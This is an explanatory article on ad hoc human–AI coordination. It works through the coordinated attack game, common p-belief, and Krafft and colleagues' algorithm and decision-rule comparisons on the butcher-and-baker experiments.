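# Modelling a human partner's expectations in ad hoc human–AI collaboration, and what simulations can show

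## Working together without an agreed plan

Ad hoc teamwork means working with a new partner, with no agreed plan and no joint training. People manage it in pick-up football games and at the scene of an accident. For artificial agents it is a research problem, and it gets harder when the partner is a person, because the person forms expectations about the agent and acts on them. Researchers have built agents that model those expectations and tested them partly in simulation and partly with live participants.

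Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) stated the problem formally in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. Their opening example is a cyclist who falls and is badly hurt in a foreign park. Several strangers run to help, all wanting the same outcome but not knowing who should do what. Somebody should phone for an ambulance and somebody should check the victim's breathing, but no one knows who has a phone or who knows first aid, and they do not all speak the same language.

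*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three conditions that define ad hoc teamwork. The agent has had no chance to arrange roles or train with its teammates. It cannot control how they behave. All of them share a common objective, though some may also have private aims that do not conflict with it. Stone and colleagues proposed a test that compares two agents by having each replace the same randomly chosen member of a team that can already do a task. The test is repeated over many teams and tasks, and the agent whose teams have the higher total score is judged the better ad hoc teammate.

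Training agents together does not ensure that they can coordinate with new partners. *NestRL* (2026) tests nine agents that learned by the same method from different random starting points, each alongside its own partner. Their success rate fell sharply when they were paired with partners from other training runs, and even two agents that had settled on the same recipe for the task could fail to coordinate. Agents built on language models also face this problem, even though they can talk to each other. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) is a benchmark in which such agents must adapt to one another in ordinary language, without shared training or an agreed protocol.

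People are harder for an artificial agent to work with than other programs are. In *Reasoning about Human Behavior in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Suriadinata, Macke and colleagues (2021) had 45 people play a worker in a small grid world. The worker walked to an assigned workstation while an artificial "fetcher" tried to guess which station it was and bring the right tool. Participants often took more steps than they needed. They also tended not to take the most legible route, the one that lets an observer work out the goal early, even when it required no extra steps. Their behaviour varied with the wording of the instructions, though only 15 people saw each wording. In *Quantifying Human Rationality in Ad-hoc Teamwork*, Hanina, Mirsky and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same recordings and found that participants nearly always acted optimally in about 60 per cent of the positions they visited. In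 another 10 per cent they almost never did, but most of those were positions that a single participant had reached once.

A human partner also watches the agent. Stone and colleagues noted that teammates may be modelling the agent while it models them, but most of their examples concerned teammates who need not know they are on a team.

### The coordinated attack game

Krafft, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination*, studied this mutual dependence in the coordinated attack game, a very small setting in which two players each choose between a risky action, A, and a safe one, B. The risky action pays only if both players choose it and conditions are right (x = 1 when they are right, x = 0 when they are wrong). The payoffs satisfy a > c > max(b, d). The numbers in brackets come from the experiment with people that supplied the paper's data.

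| Own choice | Partner's choice | Own payoff if x = 1 | Own payoff if x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | a (1.1) | d (0.4) |
| A | B | b (0) | b (0) |
| B | either | c (1) | c (1) |

Suppose a player is certain that x = 1 and puts probability q on the partner choosing A. Choosing A is then worth qa + (1 − q)b on average, while choosing B is worth c whatever the partner does. So A is at least as good as B when

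qa + (1 − q)b ≥ c, which rearranges to q ≥ (c − b)/(a − b).

The right-hand side is the risk threshold, p*, the lowest probability of the partner joining in at which the risky action is worth taking. With a = 1.1, b = 0 and c = 1, p* is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The threshold is high because the player risks a certain payoff of 1 to gain an extra 0.1, so the partner must be at least ten times as likely to join in as not.

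The payoff d drops out of the formula only because the player is certain about the conditions. Without that certainty, joining in is harder to justify. Even if the partner is sure to choose A, the player needs 1.1r + 0.4(1 − r) ≥ 1, where r is the probability that conditions are right. This means r must be at least 0.86.

Even when both players know the conditions, the best choice depends on what each expects the other to do. If each expects the other to choose A, then A is best for both, and the same is true of B. These expectations depend on what each player thinks the other has heard.

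Suppose Ann knows that x = 1 and knows that Ben knows it too, but Ben does not know whether Ann knows. If she does not, she will play safe, so he should also play safe unless he is at least 91 per cent confident that she will join in. Ann can work this out, and she should then play safe too, although both know that the joint action would be better. Telling Ben that Ann knows only creates the same problem one level up, because Ann may not know that he has been told. Removing the problem completely requires common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

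### Why messages leave a doubt

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, proved that sending more messages cannot solve this problem if messages may fail to arrive. They used an older puzzle that gives the game its name. Two divisions of an army sit on separate hilltops with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, and a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured.

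General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn, and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived and will not attack without knowing, so B sends back a confirmation. B then cannot tell whether the confirmation arrived. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge about what the other general knows, and the generals need every level, so no finite number of messages is enough.

The proof is by induction on the number of messages delivered. If none are delivered, there is no joint attack, because the generals start without a plan. Suppose k messages are not enough for a joint attack but k + 1 are. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Under the plan, neither general ever attacks alone, so the other general must attack even if that message is lost. So the last message was unnecessary and k messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption.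 Therefore, under any plan that rules out a lone attack, neither general ever attacks, even if every message gets through.

This result concerns guarantees. Halpern and Moses add that generals who would settle for a high probability of attacking together can achieve it, under suitable assumptions about message delivery. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that for players who care about their payoffs, even a long string of confirmations may not be a practical substitute for common knowledge. Their strategic position can be very different from one of common knowledge, however many statements of the form "Ann knows that Ben knows that Ann knows" are true, so long as the number is finite.

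Suppose only Ann learns whether the conditions are right. If they are, her computer notifies Ben's, and the two computers then confirm receipt back and forth until a message is lost. Each message has a small probability ε of being lost. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent. When Ann's last message gets no answer, either that message was lost (probability ε) or Ben's reply was (probability (1 − ε)ε). The chance that Ben never received it is therefore 1/(2 − ε), slightly more than one half.

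If Ben has received no message, he will conclude that conditions are bad and play safe, unless good conditions were almost certain beforehand. If Ann has sent only one message, she thinks it more likely than not that Ben received nothing. She therefore puts the probability of his joining below one half, far short of the 0.91 threshold, and plays safe. Ben, having sent one reply, reasons the same way about Ann, and the same argument applies after any number of confirmations. The argument would fail at Ann's first step if the threshold were somewhat below one half, so whether this doubt rules out coordination depends on the payoffs.

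For an agent that has to act, the useful quantity is a degree of shared belief. Krafft and colleagues used common p-belief, the graded version of common knowledge, in which everyone assigns a claim a probability of at least p, assigns a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on.

### Predicting a person and modelling what the person expects

An agent can hold two different models of its partner, which are easily confused. A first-order model represents what the person knows, wants or will do, while a second-order model represents what the person believes about the agent. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes planning around a person who behaves independently of the robot, which uses a first-order model, from planning around a person who takes the robot into account, which uses a second-order model.

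*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the two lead to different actions. A person and an AI agent need both an extinguisher and a hydrant to put out a fire. They cannot talk, but they can see each other move. The hydrant is the tool closest to the person, and the agent has a longer trip to the extinguisher than to the hydrant. A first-order model predicts that the person will simply walk to the hydrant, so the agent heads for the extinguisher. But if the person watches the agent and adjusts, the agent does better to head for the hydrant. The person sees where it is going and fetches the extinguisher, and the pair finish sooner.

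The gain depends on the person watching the agent. If the person walks to the nearest tool regardless, both will end up at the hydrant and neither will take the extinguisher. Unlike in the coordinated attack game, the agent in the fire task can change the person's belief by moving. In the attack game, both players choose once and at the same time, so a second-order model helps the agent only to predict better whether the person will join in.

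A good enough first-order model might do the same job. Given plenty of records of people responding to partners, an agent could learn that people turn towards the extinguisher when it heads for the hydrant, without representing anyone's beliefs. A second-order model might add sensible predictions for situations the records do not cover. Models of behaviour alone have had successes. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), an agent that adapts to a new partner's strategy earned significantly higher team scores than two baseline agents in a study with 119 participants. Results with artificial teammates are more mixed. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for ad hoc teamwork, compares training methods under equal computing budgets. No method was best throughout, and modelling the teammate helped mainly in scenarios built around roles.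 Second-order models therefore need to be compared with competent first-order ones, because beating an agent with no model of its partner would prove little.

There is some evidence that people's behaviour can inform a second-order model. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, ran an online study in which people steered an avatar past a virtual agent, and the participants' choices of move carried information about how they pictured that agent. Building the model is still awkward. You et al. describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which a collaborating person's behaviour depends on the robot's behaviour, which the designer is still trying to work out. To get round this, they compute what the person would do if able to control the robot as well, then extract from that plan a model of the person acting alone.

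Level-k reasoning, an idea from economics, avoids circular reasoning about each other's expectations by stopping at a fixed depth. A level-0 player ignores the others, and a level-k player responds to partners assumed to be at level k − 1. In the fire task, a level-0 person walks to the nearest tool. A level-1 person watches the agent, assumes it is a level-0 player heading for one tool, and goes to the other. An agent that plans for a level-1 person will head for the hydrant. Common knowledge has no such stopping point, and experiments are needed to determine whether people reason to a fixed depth or respond to something closer to common p-belief. Yu and colleagues used level-k reasoning and tested their agents with live participants.

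Live participants take time and money, so researchers often train or test an agent with a stand-in. The stand-in can be a set of recorded human choices, which Krafft and colleagues used to score their agent. It can be a short program of hand-written decision rules, such as the *JaxAHT* teammates that collect food in a fixed order or wait for a partner before acting. It can also be an imitation model, a program trained to copy recorded human actions, which Yu and colleagues used as their level-0 player.

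The person in the fire example changes course when they see the agent move, but a stand-in will do that only if its data or rules include such a response. This raises the question of whether a second-order model helps an agent work with a person it has never met more than a good forecast of that person's behaviour would, and what kind of test would show that it does.

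## Computing how far a belief is shared

The choice in the coordinated attack game depends on how far the two players share the belief that conditions are right. Common p-belief expresses this as a number between 0 and 1. Its definition involves infinitely many levels of belief about belief, so no program can check them one by one. Krafft and colleagues used a theorem from game theory to avoid checking every level, and offered what they believed was the first algorithm for computing common p-belief.

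### States, information and belief

*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) gives an example with six equally likely states, small enough to work by hand. It can be described as the roll of a fair die that neither Ann nor Ben can see, though each hears a partial report of the result.

| Roll | Ann hears | Ben hears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 1, 3 or 4 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 2, 5 or 6 |
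| 3 | 3 | 1, 3 or 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1, 3 or 4 |
| 5 | 5 or 6 | 2, 5 or 6 |
| 6 | 5 or 6 | 2, 5 or 6 |

A state is one complete way things could be, including what each player has heard. Here the roll determines all of this, so there are six states. An event is a set of states. Suppose Ann and Ben care whether the roll is low, meaning 3 or less. That event is {1, 2, 3}.

A player's information partition groups together the states that the player cannot tell apart. Ann's groups are {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}, and Ben's are {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5, 6}. Both players know the whole table, so each knows what the other would hear after any roll.

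A player p-believes an event if, given what the player has heard, the event has probability at least p. In symbols, player i p-believes event E at state ω when

P_i(E | ω) = μ(E ∩ Π_i(ω)) / μ(Π_i(ω)) ≥ p.

Here Π_i(ω) is the group in player i's partition that contains ω, and μ is the prior, the probability both players gave to each state before hearing anything. After a roll of 3, Ben hears "1, 3 or 4". Two of those three rolls are low, so he believes with probability 2/3 that the roll is low, which means he 0.6-believes it but does not 0.7-believe it.

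Believing something with probability 1 is nearly the same as knowing it. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, notes that they differ when a player cannot rule out a state that had zero prior probability. The player is then certain that the state does not hold, but does not strictly know it. The examples here have no such states.

An event is p-evident if every player p-believes it whenever it happens. On a roll of 1, Ann hears "1 or 2" and gives the event {1, 3} probability 1/2, while Ben gives it 2/3. On a roll of 3, Ann is certain of the event and Ben again gives it 2/3. The lowest of these probabilities is 1/2, so {1, 3} is 1/2-evident. A public announcement is 1-evident because everyone knows about it whenever it happens.

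An event is common p-belief if both players p-believe it, both p-believe that both p-believe it, and so on. In this example, "low" is never common 0.6-belief. Ann 0.6-believes it on rolls of 1, 2 and 3, and Ben does on 1, 3 and 4, so both do on 1 and 3. The second level requires both to 0.6-believe {1, 3}. On a roll of 1, Ann gives {1, 3} a probability of only 1/2, so only the roll of 3 remains. The third level requires both to 0.6-believe {3}, but on a roll of 3 Ben gives it a probability of only 1/3, so this level fails on every roll. If p is lowered to 0.5, both players p-believe {1, 3} on rolls of 1 and 3, so every level holds and "low" is common 0.5-belief on both rolls.

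Morris's iterated p-belief follows a single chain of beliefs: Ann believes the roll is low, Ben believes that Ann believes it, Ann believes that Ben believes that she does, and so on. Morris shows that this is a weaker condition than common p-belief. After a roll of 3, every link of the chain holds at 0.6, whether it starts with Ann or with Ben. Common 0.6-belief still fails, because it requires each player to give at least 0.6 to both players' beliefs holding together. Ben gives 2/3 to Ann believing that the roll is low (rolls 1 and 3) and 2/3 to Ann believing that he believes it is low (rolls 3 and 4), but only 1/3 to both (roll 3).

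Iterated p-belief and common p-belief can differ widely. Morris shows how to construct cases in which an event is almost always iterated 0.99-belief but never even common 0.51-belief. Common p-belief is the right notion for equilibrium, where each player's choice is the best reply to the other's, while iterated p-belief suits players who keep adjusting to each other's previous strategy.

More information can also make a belief less widely shared. In another of Morris's examples, two people who have heard nothing both think an event is nearly certain, so it is common p-belief for a high p. Each then gets a partial report about the state, and the groups in one person's partition straddle the boundaries between groups in the other's. The event is then not common p-belief at any state for any p of one half or more.

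### From an endless hierarchy to one event

In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) proved that a single event can replace the infinite hierarchy. An event E is common p-belief at a state exactly when that state belongs to some p-evident event F and every player p-believes E throughout F.

In the die example, E is "low" and F is {1, 3}. F is enough because, at every state in it, both players p-believe E and both p-believe F. Since both p-believe E wherever F holds, p-believing F means they also p-believe that both p-believe E. Repeating this step gives every higher level of the hierarchy.

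Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, prove the converse and a more general version of the theorem. Let F be the set of states where every level of the hierarchy holds, and suppose F is not empty. Because players know their own beliefs, going up a level can only remove states from the set where the hierarchy holds so far. If there are finitely many states, this must stop, and the set that remains is F. Both players then p-believe F at every state in F, so F is p-evident.

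A program therefore needs only to find a suitable set of states, and it can check any candidate with a finite number of sums. It does not need to represent beliefs about beliefs. The result also makes common p-belief more plausible as an account of human thinking. Krafft and colleagues grant that people are unlikely to hold infinitely many nested beliefs, but recognising that something has happened in public requires much less.

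The theorem also quantifies the doubt in the electronic mail game, which Liang describes as a list of states, one for each further message sent. In the first state where the exchange has reached a given message, one player suspects that it stopped one message earlier, and so assigns a probability slightly below one half to its having reached that message.

An event with stronger support would have to include every earlier state, back to the start, where Ben thinks conditions are probably bad. So common belief in good conditions stays just under one half however many confirmations arrive. If messages could never get lost, it would be 1.

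### The algorithm step by step

Krafft and colleagues' algorithm takes an event C, such as "conditions are right", and one player's information. It returns the largest p for which that player p-believes that C is common p-belief.

1. Start with the set of all states.
2. At each state in the set, work out how strongly each player believes C and how strongly each player believes that the true state is in the set. The lowest of all these numbers is the set's evidence level, p.
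3. Remove any state at which one of those beliefs is p or lower. Each removal can weaken the players' belief in what is left, so check again, and keep removing until every belief at every remaining state is above p.
4. If the player's information is compatible with any remaining state, return to step 2 with the smaller set. Otherwise stop and report the last evidence level.

In the die example, the full set has evidence level 0, because on a 4, 5 or 6 Ann knows that the roll is not low. Removing those rolls leaves {1, 2, 3}. The weakest belief is now Ben's on a roll of 2, when he gives a probability of 1/3 to the roll being low, so the level is 1/3. Removing the 2 leaves {1, 3}, with level 1/2. The next round removes the 1, because on that roll Ann gives {1, 3} a probability of 1/2. Only the 3 is left, and it is removed too, because Ben gives it a probability of only 1/3.

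The answer depends on what the player has heard, not on the true state. After a roll of 4, Ben hears "1, 3 or 4". He cannot rule out {1, 3}, so the algorithm returns 1/2 for him, although the roll is not low and Ann knows it. An agent can run the same calculation from a person's position if it knows what the person has heard.

In step 4, it is enough to check whether the player can rule out the remaining set completely, because a player's beliefs are the same at all the states the player cannot tell apart. If one of those states is in a p-evident set, the player must give that whole set probability at least p.

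The algorithm also never discards a state that it needs later. If a player's belief in the current set is at most p at some state, that player's belief in any subset is also at most p there, so the state cannot belong to a better-supported subset. Krafft and colleagues also prove that the union of two p-evident events is p-evident, and that the same holds when players must p-believe C at every state in the events. Each value of p therefore has one largest suitable set, and the sets for higher values of p lie inside those for lower ones. For a given C, every finite state space has exactly one such nested sequence. Both players share it and differ only in where they stop.

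The algorithm removes states one at a time and never puts one back, so with n states it makes at most n removals. Before each removal it may have to recheck up to n states, adding up at most n probabilities for each. Even a naive version therefore needs a number of operations that grows roughly as n³. Searching every possible set of states would instead mean examining 2ⁿ sets, which is 262,144 for just 18 states.

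The number of states can itself be enormous, however. A state is a combination of facts, so each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, and twenty independent ones give more than a million. Krafft and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave a faster method to future work.

Their algorithm also requires a finite number of states, so it does not cover players who see a continuous quantity such as a distance. The theory does cover them, because Kajii and Morris removed the restriction in Monderer and Samet's original theorem to at most countably many possible signals. Kajii and Morris also describe how sensitive common p-belief is to noise. Suppose two people each read a number, and their readings never differ by more than a small error. For p above one half, a large class of events can never be common p-belief if the error is small but not zero. If there is no error,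 the same events are common p-belief whenever they are true. Leaving a small source of error out of a model can therefore change whether an event is found to be common p-belief.

Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, propose a different measure of closeness to common knowledge that also works for continuous quantities. They look for an event that each player's information almost settles and that lies almost entirely inside the event of interest, with a separate tolerance for each "almost". Both tolerances are fractions of that event's probability. The measure therefore describes a range of situations rather than the one a player is in, so it is a less direct guide to a single decision.

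### The messenger and the loudspeaker

Krafft and colleagues applied the algorithm to a story from an experiment that Kyle Thomas and colleagues published in 2014. The participant plays a baker who can make hot dogs with the butcher or work alone. Hot dogs are the risky joint action, and they pay better only on days when their price is right (x = 1). The participant learns that today is such a day. Four versions of the story differ in what the participant hears about the butcher:

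- In the private version, the messenger who brought the price has not seen the butcher today and cannot say what he knows.
- In the secondary version, the butcher already knows the price but is not aware that the participant knows it.
- In the tertiary version, the messenger is on his way to tell the butcher the price, and will add that the participant knows it. The butcher will not be aware that the participant knows about this visit.
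- In the common-knowledge version, a loudspeaker announces the price to everyone.

To turn these into states, Krafft and colleagues wrote two world models, which are short programs that generate random stories and record what each player observes. In the messenger model, the price is right with probability δ = 0.25. Ann is the first player on the messenger's round, and Ben is the second. The messenger independently visits each of them with probability one half. Half of his visits are short and half are long, and players learn more from the long ones.

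| Visit | What Ann learns | What Ben learns |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Short | Whether the price is right | Whether the price is right, and whether Ann had a visit |
| Long | Whether the price is right, and which kind of visit Ben will get, if any | Whether the price is right, and which kind of visit Ann had, if any |

There are two possibilities for the price, three for Ann and three for Ben, which makes 18 states. A second program builds each player's information partition by grouping the states in which that player observes exactly the same things. After a short visit with good news, for instance, Ann cannot distinguish three states, one for each thing that might happen to Ben.

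The algorithm, with C as the event that the price is right, then produces four nested sets.

| States in the set | Which ones | Evidence level | Weakest belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | All | 0 | A player who has had a visit knows that the price is wrong |
| 10 | Price right, or price wrong and no visits | 0.25 | A player without a visit gives 0.25 to the price being right |
| 4 | Price right, a visit to each player | 0.5 | After a short visit, Ann gives 0.5 to Ben getting one |
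| 1 | Price right, a long visit to each player | 1 | Both players are certain |

The first round removes the eight states in which the price is wrong and at least one player knows it. The second removes six more, in which some player has had no visit and so still relies on the prior. In the last step, with four states left, the algorithm first removes the two in which Ann has a short visit. It then rechecks the state in which Ann has a long visit and Ben a short one. Ben knows that Ann had a visit but not which kind, so that removal took away half the probability in his group. His belief in the remaining states is 0.5, so the algorithm removes this state too.

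In the private version, the participant takes Ann's place. Krafft and colleagues assume that she has had a long visit and knows that Ben will get none. That state is in the set of ten but not in the set of four, so the value is 0.25. She knows that the price is right, but also that Ben can rely only on the prior.

In the secondary version, the messenger has already been to the butcher, so the participant takes Ben's place. Ben has had a long visit and knows that Ann had a short one. That state is in the set of four but not in the last set, so the value is 0.5. In the tertiary version, the participant is Ann again, but she has had a long visit and Ben a short one. That state is also in the set of four but not in the last set, so the value is again 0.5.

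The loudspeaker version has a simpler model. The price is right with probability 0.25, and with probability 0.5 the loudspeaker tells both players whether it is. That gives four states. The full set has level 0, because both players may have heard that the price is wrong. Removing that state leaves three, with a level of 0.25, because players who have heard no announcement still give the price a 0.25 chance of being right. The next round leaves only the state in which the loudspeaker has announced that the price is right, at level 1. A participant who has heard this announcement gets the value 1. Of the four versions, only this one has a value above the game's risk threshold of 0.91.

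The secondary and tertiary values are equal because both situations contain the same amount of doubt, at different depths. In the secondary version, Ann knows the price but assigns a probability of only 0.5 to Ben knowing it. In the tertiary version, each player knows the price and knows that the other does, but Ben does not know whether Ann's visit was long. If it was short, she would assign a probability of only 0.5 to his having heard anything. Krafft and colleagues explain that common p-belief is only as strong as the weakest belief at any level. Moving the doubt one level deeper therefore does not raise the value.

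### Choices left to the modeller

The algorithm is exact, but a person has to supply the world model, the prior and an interpretation of the wording. For example, Krafft and colleagues took "not aware" to mean that the butcher could have heard the fact, and they gave that a probability of one half. A reader might just as well take it to mean that the butcher has never considered that the messenger might visit the bakery.

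They also saw two ways to read the private version. The messenger is either letting the participant know that he will not visit the butcher or not saying what he plans to do. They chose the first reading. Under the second, the participant has had only a short visit and cannot rule out the set of four states, so the value rises to 0.5.

The table below shows how the four values respond when one setting changes at a time.

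| Setting | Private | Secondary | Tertiary | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Prior δ of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Messenger does not reveal his plans in the private version | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability 0.8 that a visit to Ann is long | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Probability 0.1 that the messenger visits Ben | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

The value for the loudspeaker stays at 1 under every change, but the order of the others is less secure. The gap between private and secondary depends on both the prior and the reading of the private version. Krafft and colleagues state that they preferred δ = 0.25 to 0.5, and the first reading to the second, because each fit the participants' choices better. Either rejected option would have closed the gap. The tie between secondary and tertiary depends on the even odds assigned to "not aware". The two values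 would differ if the messenger were more likely to make long visits to Ann or unlikely to visit Ben at all.

The definitions also assume, as Liang notes, that every player knows the full list of states and everyone's information partition. In the story, this means the butcher and the baker both know how the messenger behaves and how likely each kind of visit is. An agent and a person who have never met may have different ideas about who has heard what. The framework can handle this by making the uncertainty part of the state. Liang's example has two states and a player who is unsure whether the other player can tell them apart. Modelling that uncertainty turns the two states into four, and each further independent doubt of this kind at least doubles the number again.

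## Predicting whether people will take the risk of coordinating

An agent that has worked out how widely a belief is shared must still predict how a person will act on it. Someone who calculates payoffs exactly will behave differently from someone who follows a rule of thumb. Krafft and colleagues therefore compared four decision rules with the choices people made in the butcher and baker experiments.

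### The butcher and baker experiments

*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) examined whether people treat common knowledge as a distinct category. The four experiments included 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played online as the butcher or the baker and earned money according to the players' choices.

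All participants learned that hot dogs, the joint product, would pay better that day. The four versions of the story (private, secondary, tertiary and common knowledge) differed in what participants heard about what their partner knew.

Thomas gave rounded results in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015). About 15 per cent of participants tried to coordinate with private knowledge, about 50 per cent with shared knowledge and about 85 per cent with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, an account of a talk that Steven Pinker gave in 2016, has slightly different figures: about 10 per cent with private knowledge, just under half with either kind of shared knowledge and about 90 per cent with common knowledge.

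Thomas also told the Harvard Gazette that the private rate stayed at about 15 per cent when the researchers changed the payoffs or the number of players. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, count this insensitivity to payoffs as evidence against standard rational choice theory. In the coordinated attack game, the payoffs set the risk threshold. If the joint product paid 2.5 instead of 1.1, with the other payoffs unchanged, the threshold would fall from 0.91 to 0.4. A player who is half sure of the partner should take the risk only at the higher payoff. How strongly the finding counts against the idea that people decide this way therefore depends on whether the payoff changes in the experiments moved the threshold past people's confidence in their partners.

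### Four rules for turning belief into choice

The first of Krafft and colleagues' rules, rational p-belief, describes a player who maximizes expected payoff. The player takes the risk only if the common p-belief in good conditions, judged from what that player has heard, is above the risk threshold. If both players follow this rule, neither can gain by abandoning it, as long as the threshold is higher than the prior probability of good conditions and any news about the conditions leaves no doubt about whether they are good. The world models for the messenger and the loudspeaker meet both requirements.

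Only the loudspeaker version has a common p-belief value above 0.91. Rational p-belief therefore predicts that everyone will join in after the loudspeaker and that nobody will in the other versions.

Matched p-belief uses the same values (0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 1) but has no threshold. Each player takes the risk with a probability equal to their value, so a player whose value is 0.25 takes it a quarter of the time. The idea comes from probability matching, which means choosing an option as often as one expects it to be right. Suppose a light appears at random, on the left in 70 per cent of trials and on the right in the rest. Someone who matches will guess left in 70 per cent of trials and be right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), whereas someone who always guesses left will be right 70 per cent of the time.

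Krafft and colleagues note that people match probabilities in many kinds of decision, although doing so does not maximize their payoff. They cite a possible justification from Edward Vul and colleagues. If thinking takes time and effort, a person may imagine just one way things could be, drawn at random in proportion to how likely it seems, and act as if it were true. Someone who believes a claim with probability 0.7 will then act on it 70 per cent of the time. This may be a sensible way to save effort when imagining more cases would improve the decision only slightly.

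Matched p-belief applies this idea loosely, because the strength of a shared belief differs from the probability that the risky action is right. In the private version, Ann knows that Ben has heard nothing. If he is cautious, he will play safe, so she has almost no reason to take the risk. Under the rule, she still takes it a quarter of the time, because Ben gives good conditions a probability of 0.25.

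The other two rules use level-k reasoning. In iterated maximization, a level-0 player behaves as if in control of both players' actions, and takes the risk whenever good conditions are likely enough. Players at higher levels choose the best reply to a partner one level down. The predictions for the four versions can be worked out one level at a time:

- **Level 0:** Everyone who knows that conditions are good takes the risk, so the rule predicts 1 in every version.
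- **Level 1:** Ann plays safe in the private version, because an uninformed level-0 Ben would. In the other versions the partner knows the price, so the prediction stays at 1.
- **Level 2:** The secondary prediction also falls to 0. Ben knows that Ann has had only a short visit from the messenger. A level-1 Ann in that position gives a probability of one half to Ben being informed, which is too low for her to take the risk.
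- **Level 3 and above:** The tertiary prediction falls to 0 as well, for the same reason one step further on. Only the loudspeaker is left, as with rational p-belief.

Iterated matching keeps the levels but replaces best replies with probabilities. A level-0 player takes the risk with a probability equal to that player's belief that conditions are good. At each higher level,

probability of taking the risk = (own belief that conditions are good) × (average probability that a partner one level down takes the risk).

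The average covers all the situations the partner might be in. In the secondary version, a level-3 Ben is certain that conditions are good and knows that Ann has had a short visit, so he needs only the figure for a level-2 Ann. She assigns a probability of one half to the messenger visiting Ben. A level-1 Ben takes the risk with probability 1 if the messenger has visited him and about 0.06 if not, so the average is about 0.53.

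In the tertiary version, a level-3 Ann has to predict what a level-2 Ben will do when he does not know whether her visit was short or long. A level-1 Ann takes the risk with probability 0.625 after a short visit and 1 after a long one, so Ben uses the average, about 0.81. Averaging reduces the effect of a doubt one level deeper. Common p-belief does not reduce it, because it depends only on the weakest belief at any level.

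### How well the rules fit

Krafft and colleagues tried every k from 0 to 5 for each of the two level-k rules and kept the best value, which was 1 for iterated maximization and 3 for iterated matching. They scored each rule by its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the predicted and actual shares. The table compares the predictions with Thomas's rounded percentages, and its last column gives each rule's mean squared error against those rounded figures.

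| | Private | Secondary | Tertiary | Common | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants taking the risk (rounded) | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 | |
| Rational p-belief | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.136 |
| Matched p-belief | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.008 |
| Iterated maximization (k = 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.136 |
| Iterated matching (k = 3) | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.034 |

Krafft and colleagues used the exact percentages from the experiment's first set of payoffs. They too found that matched p-belief had the lowest error and that iterated matching came second.

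The two maximizing rules do badly because they predict the same choice for everyone in the same position, so their predictions can only be 0 or 1. When about half of the participants take the risk, either prediction is wrong by about a half. Iterated maximization has the same rounded error at levels 1, 2 and 3, although the three versions differ in which of the middle conditions they predict will produce coordination. Krafft and colleagues also tried level-0 players who always take the risk or who choose at random, and their conclusions did not change.

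Matched p-belief was the only rule to predict a low rate in the private version, equal rates of about one half in the secondary and tertiary versions, and a high rate in the common (loudspeaker) version. Krafft and colleagues consider this pattern their strongest evidence. They found no formulation of the story in which a level-k rule predicted equal rates in the secondary and tertiary versions and still predicted the private and common versions well. Iterated matching predicts a gap of 28 percentage points between the secondary and tertiary versions, and chance is unlikely to have hidden a gap that large. If the 1,033 participants were spread evenly over four experiments and four versions, each group would have had about 65 people, and two such groups with the same underlying rate would usually differ by less than 17 points.

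But the tie may have a simpler explanation. Bolander and colleagues point out that people in some of these studies had trouble distinguishing between depths of shared knowledge. Participants who read both the secondary and tertiary stories as roughly "he knows, but there is some catch" would respond to them the same way, even if they weren't sensitive to the weakest belief in a hierarchy. We can't tell from choice rates alone which explanation is right.

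We also can't tell from the overall rate of risk-taking whether individuals choose at random. The rate would be 50 per cent if every participant mentally tossed a coin, but also if half of them always took the risk and the other half never did. Krafft and colleagues raise a version of the second possibility, in which people may maximize their payoffs but interpret the story differently, and matched p-belief may approximate the mixture. An agent that meets a person only once would make the same prediction either way. An agent that meets the same person again should learn much more from the first choice if people differ than if they all choose at random.

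The comparison has only four data points, and Krafft and colleagues had no separate data to check the winning rule on. They call the results "only suggestive". They also used the same prior of 0.25 and the same reading of the private version for every rule. They had preferred these settings because they gave a better fit, but the settings did not help all the rules equally.

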